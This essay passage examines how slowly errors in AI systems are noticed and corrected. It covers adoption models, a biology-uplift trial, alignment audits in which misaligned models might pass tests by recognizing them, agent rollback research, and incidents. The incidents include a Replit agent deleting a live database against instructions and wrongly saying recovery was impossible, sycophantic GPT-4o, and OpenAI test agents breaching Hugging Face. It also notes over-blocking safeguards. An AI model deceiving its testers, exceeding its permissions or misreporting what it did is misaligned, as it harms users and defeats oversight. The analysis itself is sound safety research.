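| 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a 27% chance of harm, the whole disagreement comes down to whether evidence requires use. A planner with a good laboratory should wait, whether or not adoption is reversible. One who can learn only by use should adopt AI everywhere if he can withdraw it, and in a little under half the economy if he can't. At 20%, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt it everywhere, so the prospect of learning makes him more cautious when adoption is irreversible. (At 30%, the manuscript's cutoff for the irreversible case would still allow a partial start, but that would lose about $0.7 billion on average, while staying out loses nothing.)

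Gans is right that people can learn some things only by using a system, so waiting won't reveal them. The water company with no neighbour to learn from faces the same problem. But his case for speed also depends on three other conditions, and all three are doubtful when the harms are serious.

His planner always learns in time to change the second period. If the signal took longer than one period to arrive, full adoption in the first would expose everyone without producing evidence in time for the second, as with the 30-day stages.

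The planner can also reverse adoption, but that does not undo harm already done. The doctors in London could easily stop the trial, but stopping it did not heal the six men. Gans's model treats damage in the first period as a loss that later benefits can outweigh. That is reasonable for lost jobs or a wave of misinformation, the kinds of harm he mainly has in mind. It does not work for harm that could kill everyone, because there might be nobody left to benefit later.

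The easiest condition to dispute is that people learn in proportion to how widely they use AI. If a harm strikes one user in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 users has a 95% chance of revealing it, and extending the trial to three million would harm many more people while revealing almost nothing new. In the London trial, the first man's reaction would have revealed nearly as much as all six did. When a small trial can reveal most of what people need to learn, the planner should run one and then wait, even if only use can reveal the harm. Gans seems to accept this in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), where he recommends more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage. The recommendation is better than the model behind it, in which using AI in 0.1% of the economy has only a 0.1% chance of revealing anything.

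Some harms appear only at scale. Gans's examples are a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but changes how people behave once everyone uses it, and AI that makes students' work harder to assess. Small trials are weak evidence about such harms. His suggestion to keep alternative designs in development is sensible, because a regulator who finds a harm late needs something to switch to. But he points out that by then the dominant design may have advanced so far that switching is very difficult, which is Collingridge's dilemma again.

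### Verdicts on last year's models

Developers may replace an AI system before even a good laboratory test of it has produced results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial by the research organization Active Site, is an example. It tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a dangerous virus. The team could measure this danger in the laboratory without anyone being harmed.

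Researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory, with safety training but no scientific guidance. They worked on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who checked their samples did not know which group had produced them. The language models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

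The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference. The group with models did better on cell culture, at 69% against 55%, though this could be due to chance. They also got further in the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, but the data were compatible with anything from a slight reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

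This result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners the skills of virologists, but weaker evidence that the models gave no help. The team had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, 237 days after the trial began. The strongest model that participants could use was GPT-5, which arrived partway through the trial. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index. In 2026, it found that 17 models had led the index since GPT-4 lost the top place in February 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, while the experiment alone took eight. By Epoch AI's scores, newer models took the lead at least four times between the end of the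 trial and the publication of its results.

The seven-week figure somewhat overstates the pace, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one too small to be statistically significant. People also keep using older models after a better one comes out. But the gap is too large for either point to matter much. By June 2026, the leading model scored 161 on the index, against 150 for GPT-5. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models can do.

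A finding that language models give beginners little or no help may not hold for more capable models. If the trial had instead found that language models double a beginner's chance of success, a more capable successor could reasonably be expected to help at least as much, unless its developer had added effective safeguards. A regulator could therefore act on evidence of danger regardless of its age, but give evidence of safety an expiry date.

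Verdicts based on a system's use can also be out of date when they arrive. If liver damage from an AI system's prescriptions takes 130 days to lead to any change, and the developer replaces the underlying model every seven weeks, the model will have been replaced twice by the time the verdict arrives. The verdict still helps if the new version has the same fault, but somebody has to test that version to find out, which starts the wait again.

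Governments face a general version of this problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

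Releasing a model too early can be harder to correct than delaying it too long. A government can lift an unnecessary delay, but it can't withdraw a model that anyone has been able to download. Delay still does harm, because people go without the benefits in the meantime, and for a medical system that may mean deaths. The dilemma also results partly from choices about how fast to release models and how much testing to fund. If a trial started before release and the next one was already planned, the evidence would still lag behind the models, but by fewer versions.

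### The first attempt that matters

AI developers have often defended releasing one system after another as a way to learn. In its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued that people and institutions need time to adapt to increasingly powerful AI, and that a series of releases, with quick learning from each, is safer than a sudden transition. This is learning by use, as in Gans's model. OpenAI also acknowledged that the balance of benefits and dangers could shift, in which case it would have to change its plans for continuous deployment.

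Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that someone will eventually run a system capable of killing everyone if its goals are wrong. The first attempt at aligning such a system has to succeed, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. Yudkowsky accepted that people can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but he expected methods that work on those systems to fail on a far more capable one, which will have options that no weaker system had.

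Replying in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed that the first critical attempt must succeed but thought that Yudkowsky tended to slide from this to a different claim, that people can learn little about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano argued that researchers can produce failures in the laboratory, study them and try out remedies, as in other fields. He worried more that nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they go on. Engineers have to fix a bridge design that fails a test, but AI developers may be able to build a more powerful system without fixing the failures their experiments revealed.

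Christiano has the better argument about whether early evidence exists. Yudkowsky's point about the critical attempt itself is true if a system can kill everyone, and it follows from the first two steps of the argument against late verdicts. The remaining question between them is whether weaker systems fail for the same reasons as the dangerous one would. This is the near-miss question again, and neither man could settle it in 2022. The incidents in "AI agents: what can be undone and how late errors were noticed" are relevant to it, but only for systems that people survived.

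Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* turns Christiano's side into a plan for early systems that are roughly as capable as a human expert. Developers train a model and then audit it with many methods, such as examining its internal workings or trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. Once the signs stop, they release the model and continue to monitor it in use. If a serious warning sign appears, they go back to looking for the cause.

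Most of this learning happens before release, so the plan relies less on late verdicts than OpenAI's does. It assumes that if a model is misaligned enough to do unrecoverable harm, some known technique can detect this before the harm occurs, so the correction delay must be shorter than the time to disaster. Anthropic supported this by saying it had seen essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing could not have caught. It made that judgement around the time of Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, so the judgement is dated, as the laboratory trial is. It would also omit any case that escaped every test.

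The plan also acknowledges that each time developers reject a model and train another, they select slightly for models that pass the tests, whether or not those models are safe. Suppose the tests catch 99% of misaligned models and never reject a good one. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, about 1% of the models that pass are misaligned. That share rises to about 50% if 99% of attempts produce a misaligned model.

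| Share of attempts that are misaligned | Average attempts until one passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 99% | 50 | 50% |

With the same tests, a developer who succeeds on the second attempt can therefore be fairly confident, while one who needed fifty attempts should not trust the result. This calculation generously assumes that the tests stay equally good. If developers learn to remove the symptoms instead of the cause, each round makes the tests worse. Anthropic thinks developers with many excellent and varied tests might repeat the process thousands of times without much damage, but with two or three tests and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could be enough to fail.

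The plan calls for about six tests because no single one is reliable. If each of six tests missed 30% of misaligned models, independently of the others, fewer than one in 1,000 would get past them all. But if one misaligned model in 20 could tell that it was being tested and behave well throughout, at least 5% would get through, however many tests the developers added. Under the plan, researchers would therefore build deliberately misaligned models and try to get them past every test. If one succeeds, the developers know they have a problem, but if none does, that is only weak evidence of safety, because there are many more ways to be misaligned than anyone can try.

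Anthropic does not claim that the approach works for systems far beyond human ability. Such systems might find ways around the tests that no human would think of, so a model that passed might still be misaligned. The company hopes that by then, well-aligned AI researchers will have found a better approach. Anthropic thereby concedes much of Yudkowsky's point and moves the critical attempt to a later system. Moving it is a gain if the earlier systems turn out to be trustworthy, but if they are not, people will be relying on untrustworthy systems to judge their successors.

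The plan also needs time. Anthropic writes that each rewind may mean discarding a large part of an expensive training run, and that competitors and regulators must give developers as long as they need. The median lead is seven weeks, so a developer who spends two months finding the cause of one warning sign can expect to lose first place.

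## AI agents: what can be undone and how late errors were noticed

Releasing a system in stages limits how many people a bad decision can reach. AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, sometimes allow another protection, because people can reverse much of what software does. If a company can restore a deleted file a month later, it matters less that nobody could tell in advance whether the agent should have deleted it. When people discover such a mistake late, they can still undo it as well as prevent similar ones.

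### Four ways to repair an agent's mistake

Suppose an online shop lets an agent run its website, and the agent makes four mistakes. It overwrites the price list, reserves the last 50 umbrellas for the wrong customer, charges someone's card twice, and emails one customer's address to another.

The shop can restore the price list from a copy it saved beforehand. It can release the umbrellas with an inverse operation, which cancels the earlier one. For the double charge, it can take a compensating action, a refund, which returns the money but not any overdraft fee the customer paid in the meantime. It can't reverse the email once the customer has read it. The shop could have avoided that mistake only by holding outgoing emails until someone checked them.

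In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed letting agents act first and having users check the result afterwards, then either keep it or undo it. They argued that people often find it easier to judge what an action did than to check the code for it in advance.

GoEX is a runtime, the software that carries out an agent's actions. When an agent calls a web service, GoEX looks in a table for a call that would undo it. If the table has none, a language model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantees nothing, and they describe their philosophy as letting the model be wrong at most once. Allowing one mistake is sensible for a chat message, but not for a tool that could delete the only copy of something on its first use. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to those calls.

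For databases, GoEX offers a more reliable option that leaves changes provisional until the user confirms or cancels them, but other users may have to wait until then. A shop could keep its database in this state for a minute while someone checks the prices, but not for the 90 days it might take to learn whether the new prices were good for business.

Patil and colleagues fall back on limiting the possible damage from actions that cannot be undone. A user might let an agent read emails but not send them, or accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to a bank account. These limits apply before the agent acts and do not depend on any verdict, so GoEX handles irreversible harm by prevention, as Nagaraj and Lee's proof requires.

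Later systems rely more on delaying effects. *Cordon* (2026) describes a design that holds all external effects until the system has checked the agent's work against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the operator's policy. If the check fails, Cordon restores the local files and data and discards the waiting effects. Once an effect has left the system, the only options are an audit or compensation. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies a similar rule to a whole task, whose effects become final only if the result meets the required conditions.

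*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that may release reversible external effects early and compensate for them if the task fails, but holds irreversible effects until the end. In tests with injected faults, this improved recovery and prevented irreversible actions from being released early, provided that they were correctly classified.

Holding an agent's action can catch only the errors that a checker can find while the action waits. Ten minutes is enough to notice a wrong address on an email, but no practical delay would reveal that the email's investment advice was bad if that took a year to become clear in the market. The added safety therefore comes from the early check, because the later verdict arrives after the action has been taken.

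### Which actions are reversible

An operator who wants to hold only irreversible actions has to know which ones they are. Waghmare and Sufi sorted agents' actions into five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely the agent may act. They applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use a common standard for connecting agents to software.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Share of tools |
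|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to undo | Act freely | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | A further action with an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation possible | Never act alone | 21.5% |

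An action counts as restorable only if it can be restored exactly, which requires a full record, the power to write it back, and no outside witnesses. An audit log may provide the record without meeting the other two requirements.

Most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that change something, Waghmare and Sufi label 115 (57%) irreversible and only 31 restorable. This weakens the case for letting agents act freely and repairing their mistakes later. But the figures count tools, not how often agents use them, and the labels are drafts that the team prepared with AI assistance.

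Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His rating matched the draft for 75, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. The sample included all 31 tools labelled restorable in the draft, but he put only two tools in that class. He rated 65 tools irreversible, compared with 34 in the draft ratings for the sample.

The review is weak evidence about which labels are right, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and, for 139 of the tools, he approved batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. Some of the disagreements came from different assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it. These assumptions correspond to two of the three conditions for restoration, and they depend on where a company uses the tool. A company should therefore test recovery in its own setting before it lets an agent act based on a label.

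### Later work makes undoing harder

Restoring even a perfect saved copy can erase work that other people have done since it was made. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four versions of a text file. An agent edited the file, and then a colleague edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text every time, but it also erased the colleague's work.

A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, did better. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

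The same thing happened in a database. The agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table destroyed the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared the two states would have passed.

The longer the correction delay, the more often this problem will arise. Suppose colleagues change a certain file at random, once every ten days on average. The chance that nobody has changed it since the agent's mistake is 90% after one day, 5% after 30 days, and about 2 in a million after 130 days, the hospital's correction delay. An action that anyone could have reversed on the day may be hard to reverse by the time a verdict arrives. Patil and colleagues warned in 2024 that people and systems may build on the mistaken state while feedback is delayed.

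Recovery can also depend on details that have little to do with the agent. When the researchers closed a browser tab with an unsaved draft in a plain text box and then reopened it, the text came back in their Chromium and Firefox tests but not in Safari. In Git, a program that stores successive versions of files, a command that normally undoes the agent's last change instead removed a colleague's newer change from the current history and left the agent's in place.

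Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, using artificial files on their own machines. The cases show that recovery can fail in these ways, but not how often it will in practice. The tests also didn't include people editing a file during recovery, which would probably make the results worse.

### The price of asking first

If late repair is unreliable, an operator can require the agent to get a person's approval before any action that would be hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often the agent would need approval by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 1,209 ordinary runs, their system would have requested approval 1,904 times. A much simpler rule, requiring approval for any action that writes or changes something, would have led to 1,895 requests. Of the 770 ordinary runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished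 without a request for approval.

Sorting actions by reversibility therefore saved people no work in this test, but it did catch more attacks in which hidden instructions led the agent to do something harmful. The researchers could trace the harmful action in 29 runs. Their system would have asked about all 29, while the simpler rule would have asked about 18. All 11 extra cases came from treating web page visits as a possible way for data to leak.

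Before each action, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) searches a handwritten set of rules for a sequence of steps that would undo it. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1 for how fully it is expected to reverse the effect, and the sequence gets the score of its weakest step. If that score is below 0.8, POLAR blocks the action instead of asking whether to proceed.

The team tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company. Average task reward rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks, where they had presumably been making many bad bookings. One stronger model's average reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. Customers often want irreversible actions, and an agent that refuses to take them fails at its job.

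Kang and colleagues point out that reward does not measure prevented harm, so the falls in reward don't prove that the blocks were mistakes. But they give an operator a reason to turn the safeguard off. An agent that asks or refuses too often will also tempt users to approve everything, which may be worse than having no check because people will believe somebody is checking.

### Recovery in practice

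Researchers have paid much more attention to what agents can remember than to how to undo the effects of those memories. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one session to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving information. Only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions that stored information had affected, and none reported how often recovery from corrupted information succeeded or what resources it required.

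These counts are rough, and the survey is incomplete. But the team searched specifically for work on rollback, so it probably did not miss a large literature. The shortage of such work matters when errors are found late, because a stored error can spread through later decisions. If the shop's agent recorded a wrong supplier address in January, correcting it in June does not show which orders went to the wrong place.

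Commercial and open-source products offer more recovery tools. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) looked for public reports of people using recovery features in 38 agent products during real work, and found 128. The run fully recovered in 19, partly recovered in 54 and failed to recover in 45. The outcome was unclear in 10.

The features that restore an earlier state did worst. Resuming from a saved checkpoint led to full recovery in one of 27 reports, and rollback in one of 15. One user told a coding agent to undo a bad edit and also lost his own unsaved changes. The colleague's paragraph in Waghmare and Sufi's test was lost in a similar way. Another user found that the undo command had reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents. A third clicked "allow always" on a stuck installation, and the agent then deleted files in the user's home folders.

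Activity logs had the best results, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures. A log shows people what happened so they can work out a repair, but it restores nothing by itself. None of the 38 products offered compensation for effects that an agent had already had on outside systems, although three research prototypes had been tested on this.

Hapuarachchi warns that these numbers are not failure rates, and they probably overstate how often recovery fails. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users was posts in public bug trackers, where people rarely report that an undo worked. AI agents also did the first rounds of labeling, though he checked every final label himself. The reports are most useful for showing how recovery fails. For example, an undo feature can work as designed and still destroy something the user wanted.

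Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, suggest that restoring agents to an earlier state may also fail because they can repeat the error. They traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again.

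The same study distinguishes missing evidence from unused evidence. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the run ended. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. For instance, one agent that needed to ask a colleague a question renamed its account to match the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

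A language model did the labelling here too, and hindsight makes it easier to spot the clue that mattered. The sample also contains only failed runs, so it leaves out any in which the agent noticed its error, fixed it and succeeded. The study therefore can't show that agents ignore most of the evidence they see, but it shows that many of these runs would have needed more than earlier signals to succeed.

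### How often agents do something irreversible

The classes describe what agents' tools could do, while Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at what agents did, using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface for developers. A tool call is a single action, such as reading a file or sending a message. About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible.

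This is far below the 21.5% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi label irreversible, but the figures are compatible because one counts calls and the other counts tools. An agent may read a thousand files for every email it sends. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where a task often takes many small edits, so sampling by call gives such tasks extra weight.

Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible. The chance that at least one is irreversible is

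*1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ = 55%*

Even if 99.2% of an agent's calls are reversible, it can still be more likely than not to make an irreversible one in an ordinary run. Over 500 calls, the chance would be 98%.

Real calls are not independent, because what an agent does depends on its task. A run of 100 calls contains 0.8 irreversible ones on average, but they may be spread unevenly across runs. If they all came from a few agents that only send messages, fewer than 1% of runs would include any. If they came one to a run, typically at the end when the agent sends its finished work, as many as 80% of runs would include one. Anthropic could not link the calls into sessions, so its data do not show which pattern is more accurate.

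The 0.8% figure is uncertain because Anthropic's model Claude labelled the calls, and the company could not inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons. If Claude missed half of the irreversible calls, the real rate would be 1.6%, and the chance of at least one irreversible call in 100 independent calls would rise from 55% to 80%. The 0.8% could also be too high, since some of the calls came from tests in which nothing real happened. The sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026.

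An irreversible action is not necessarily harmful. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, and most such emails are presumably fine. The low rate makes it easier to decide where to put safeguards, because a person could check every irreversible action with a fraction of the effort of checking all actions. At a million calls a day, that would still mean 8,000 checks.

Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. As people gain experience, they seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

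Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That is convincing for a series of edits that a programmer can test and reverse. But when an action is irreversible, stepping in helps only if the person does it beforehand, and an agent can send an email faster than anyone can reach for the stop button.

### A deleted database and a withdrawn model

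Incidents show which part of the correction delay (signal, recognition or response) took longest, and how much anyone could repair afterwards.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. According to his public posts, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. The loss was visible immediately because the records were gone, and Lemkin recognized what had happened when he questioned the agent.

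The agent said that the deletion was permanent and that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. Replit's chief executive apologized and said the company would keep development databases separate from live ones, which prevents such deletions rather than reversing them.

OpenAI also had a saved earlier version to return to when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, went wrong. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI describes how it discovered the problem in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

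Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its other tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Complaints arrived quickly. OpenAI recognized the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began a full return to the old version, which took about 24 hours.

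The whole correction took about four days, compared with the hospital's 130. But around 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time, so many people were exposed even in those few days. OpenAI could restore the old model exactly, but that would not undo any decision somebody had already made on the replaced model's advice, such as quitting a job or stopping medication.

OpenAI also relied on the wrong evidence. It counted users' immediate approval in favour of the update, while its testers had noticed the real problem but could not measure it. A longer trial using the same approval ratings might only have made the company more confident in the update.

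### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had a warning before the breach began.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first alert |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, but the test run continues | 0 |
| 4 July | An internal service fails, and OpenAI takes it offline and revokes credentials | 7 |
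| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests | 10 |
| 9–13 July | Agents carry out the actions that Hugging Face later traces | 12–16 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 19 |
| 19 July | OpenAI investigates the earlier activity and starts revoking more credentials | 22 |
| 20 July | OpenAI realizes that its own agents were responsible | 23 |

Axios reports the alert in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and CyberScoop gives the dates when OpenAI stopped and resumed. Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026). Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) covers the events of 19 and 20 July.

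Hugging Face's correction delay was short. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, says the company detected and responded to the intrusion earlier that week. The first traced action was on 9 July, so the company probably noticed the intrusion four to seven days later.

A safeguard against misuse made the attack on Hugging Face harder to investigate. The company wanted AI models to help analyse the records of the attack, but two Anthropic models refused because the records contained real attack commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an openly available Chinese model.

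OpenAI took longer to learn that its own agents had carried out the attack. It still didn't know on 16 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about the disclosed attack. It found out only on 20 July, 11 days after the first traced action, when it asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. The delay did not slow Hugging Face's response, because Hugging Face could shut the intruders out without identifying them. But until OpenAI knew, it had no reason to look for the cause in its own tests.

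Hugging Face could repair only part of the damage. Revoking the credentials stopped anyone from using them again, and the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. But the agents had already reached private data, including five customer datasets, and the company could not undo that. Under the third condition for exact restoration, that harm was irreversible as soon as it happened. Whether it was serious depends on what the data contained and who kept copies.

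The account of the breach also kept changing after the response was over, so a company that waited for a settled account would have acted at least two weeks too late. On 16 July Hugging Face was still assessing whether the breach had affected customers. It was reconstructed more fully on 27 July, and Dubach describes later corrections to the length of the attack, the description of the datasets and the role of third parties.

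The near-miss argument holds that verdicts on small errors can arrive in time to prevent large ones. The closest test of it here is the alert of 27 June, which came 12 days before the first traced action at Hugging Face. Nothing changed for a week. OpenAI stepped in on 4 July because a service had failed, and it seems to have treated the matter as a fault in that service. Willison's dates suggest that OpenAI did not recognize the activity as an attack by its agents until 19 July, after it had resumed the tests and the larger breach was over.

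This supports both parts of Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky. Weaker systems produce useful warnings, but nothing forces a developer to understand them before carrying on. Hindsight probably makes the alert look clearer than it was, since security teams see many alarms that turn out to be harmless. But a developer can decide in advance that a certain kind of alarm stops the run until somebody has explained it. That rule would have delayed OpenAI's testing by some days, and it might have prevented the breach at Hugging Face.

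Outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the agents' behaviour, but only for 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the first alert and the week in which the run continued. OpenAI also had outside security advisers, including CrowdStrike, check what the models did and whom it affected (OpenAI, 2026). The public still depends largely on OpenAI's own report for information about the first alert, which came early enough to matter but which the company missed.

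## Early indicators, simulation and liability as substitutes

When a verdict would come too late, people can use an early indicator, a quickly measured quantity that stands in for the slow outcome they care about. Medical researchers call this a surrogate endpoint. For example, doctors may check after two months whether a cancer drug has shrunk a tumour instead of waiting years to see whether patients live longer.

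Suppose drugs that damage the liver after 90 days also raise the level of an enzyme in the blood within a week. If the hospital in the earlier example acts on the enzyme, its correction delay falls from 130 days to 47, and 940 patients receive drugs chosen by the system in that time instead of 2,600. A blood test is a cheap way to protect patients, but only if the enzyme reliably predicts the liver damage.

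### What an indicator must do

An indicator can predict an outcome and still be useless for judging a treatment. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer, but scrubbing them doesn't prevent it. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard, which *Informed decision-making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, sets out. A test of whether a treatment affects the indicator must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. His main criterion is

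*λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)*

where λ is the rate at which patients suffer the outcome at time t, S is the indicator's history up to then, and Z is the treatment. Once we know a patient's enzyme levels, knowing which drug he took must tell us nothing more about the risk to his liver. The enzyme must also predict the damage, and a drug's effect on the enzyme must change the average risk of damage. A new drug that harms the liver without raising the enzyme would break the main criterion, because a patient with a normal reading would be in more danger on that drug than on another.

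*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this standard very high and probably unrealistic. Researchers often use a working version with four tests, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* applies to multiple sclerosis. The treatment must significantly improve the outcome, it must significantly improve the indicator, the indicator and outcome must be correlated, and the treatment's effect on the outcome must no longer be statistically significant after adjustment for the indicator. An indicator can pass the last test just because the trial is too small to detect the remaining effect. The first test requires waiting for the outcome, so researchers can validate an indicator only on treatments whose effects on the outcome are already known.

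Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early indicators, which together are more likely to capture everything a treatment does. Their method has three steps:

1. In old records where the late outcome Y is known, estimate its average for people with given early indicators S and given characteristics X. This estimate is the surrogate index, *μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]*.
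2. In a new experiment, measure the early indicators and work out the index for each person.
3. Subtract the average index of the untreated group from that of the treated group. If a coin toss decided who got the treatment, the difference estimates the effect on the late outcome.

Suppose old records show that 10% of patients with a raised enzyme suffer liver damage, compared with 1% of the rest. A new AI system's prescriptions raise the enzyme in 15% of patients, and the doctors' prescriptions raise it in 5%. The index then predicts liver damage in 2.35% of the system's patients and 1.45% of the doctors', and the hospital has these predictions after a week.

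The prediction depends on three assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states formally. Here A is the treatment, Y(a) and S(a) are what would happen under treatment a, and G shows whether a person belongs to the experiment (E) or the old records. The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given".

- Unconfoundedness: *A ⊥ (Y(a), S(a)) | X, G = E*. Among similar patients in the experiment, nothing that affects their health also decided who got which treatment. A coin toss guarantees this.
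- Surrogacy: *A ⊥ Y | S, X, G = E*. The treatment affects the late outcome only through the early indicators, and no hidden factor drives both. This is Prentice's main criterion again.
- Comparability: *G ⊥ Y | S, X*. The same early readings mean the same thing in the experiment as in the old records.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California. Employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, seven and a half years sooner and with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited. But they could confirm this only because the nine years had already passed. Job training is also similar from one decade to the next, whereas the hospital's records cover only familiar treatments. Comparability is therefore most doubtful for unfamiliar treatments, where the AI system is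 most useful.

### Drugs that fixed the heartbeat and killed the patients

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs can suppress the extra beats. In the 1980s it was reasonable to expect that this would save lives, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether it did.

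The researchers recruited survivors with at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first gave the patients one of three drugs and recorded their heartbeats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Only those patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo, without telling them or their doctors which. So the early indicator had already improved in every patient who took a drug in the main trial.

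Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* records that enrolment began in June 1987 and that the researchers stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989. The table shows the final count of deaths after an average of ten months. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* gives the same totals.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
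| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

At the placebo rate, about 26 of the treated patients would have died, so the drugs probably killed about 37 people in the trial. The result surprised the researchers even more because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from arrhythmia, as Pratt and Moye pointed out in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*.

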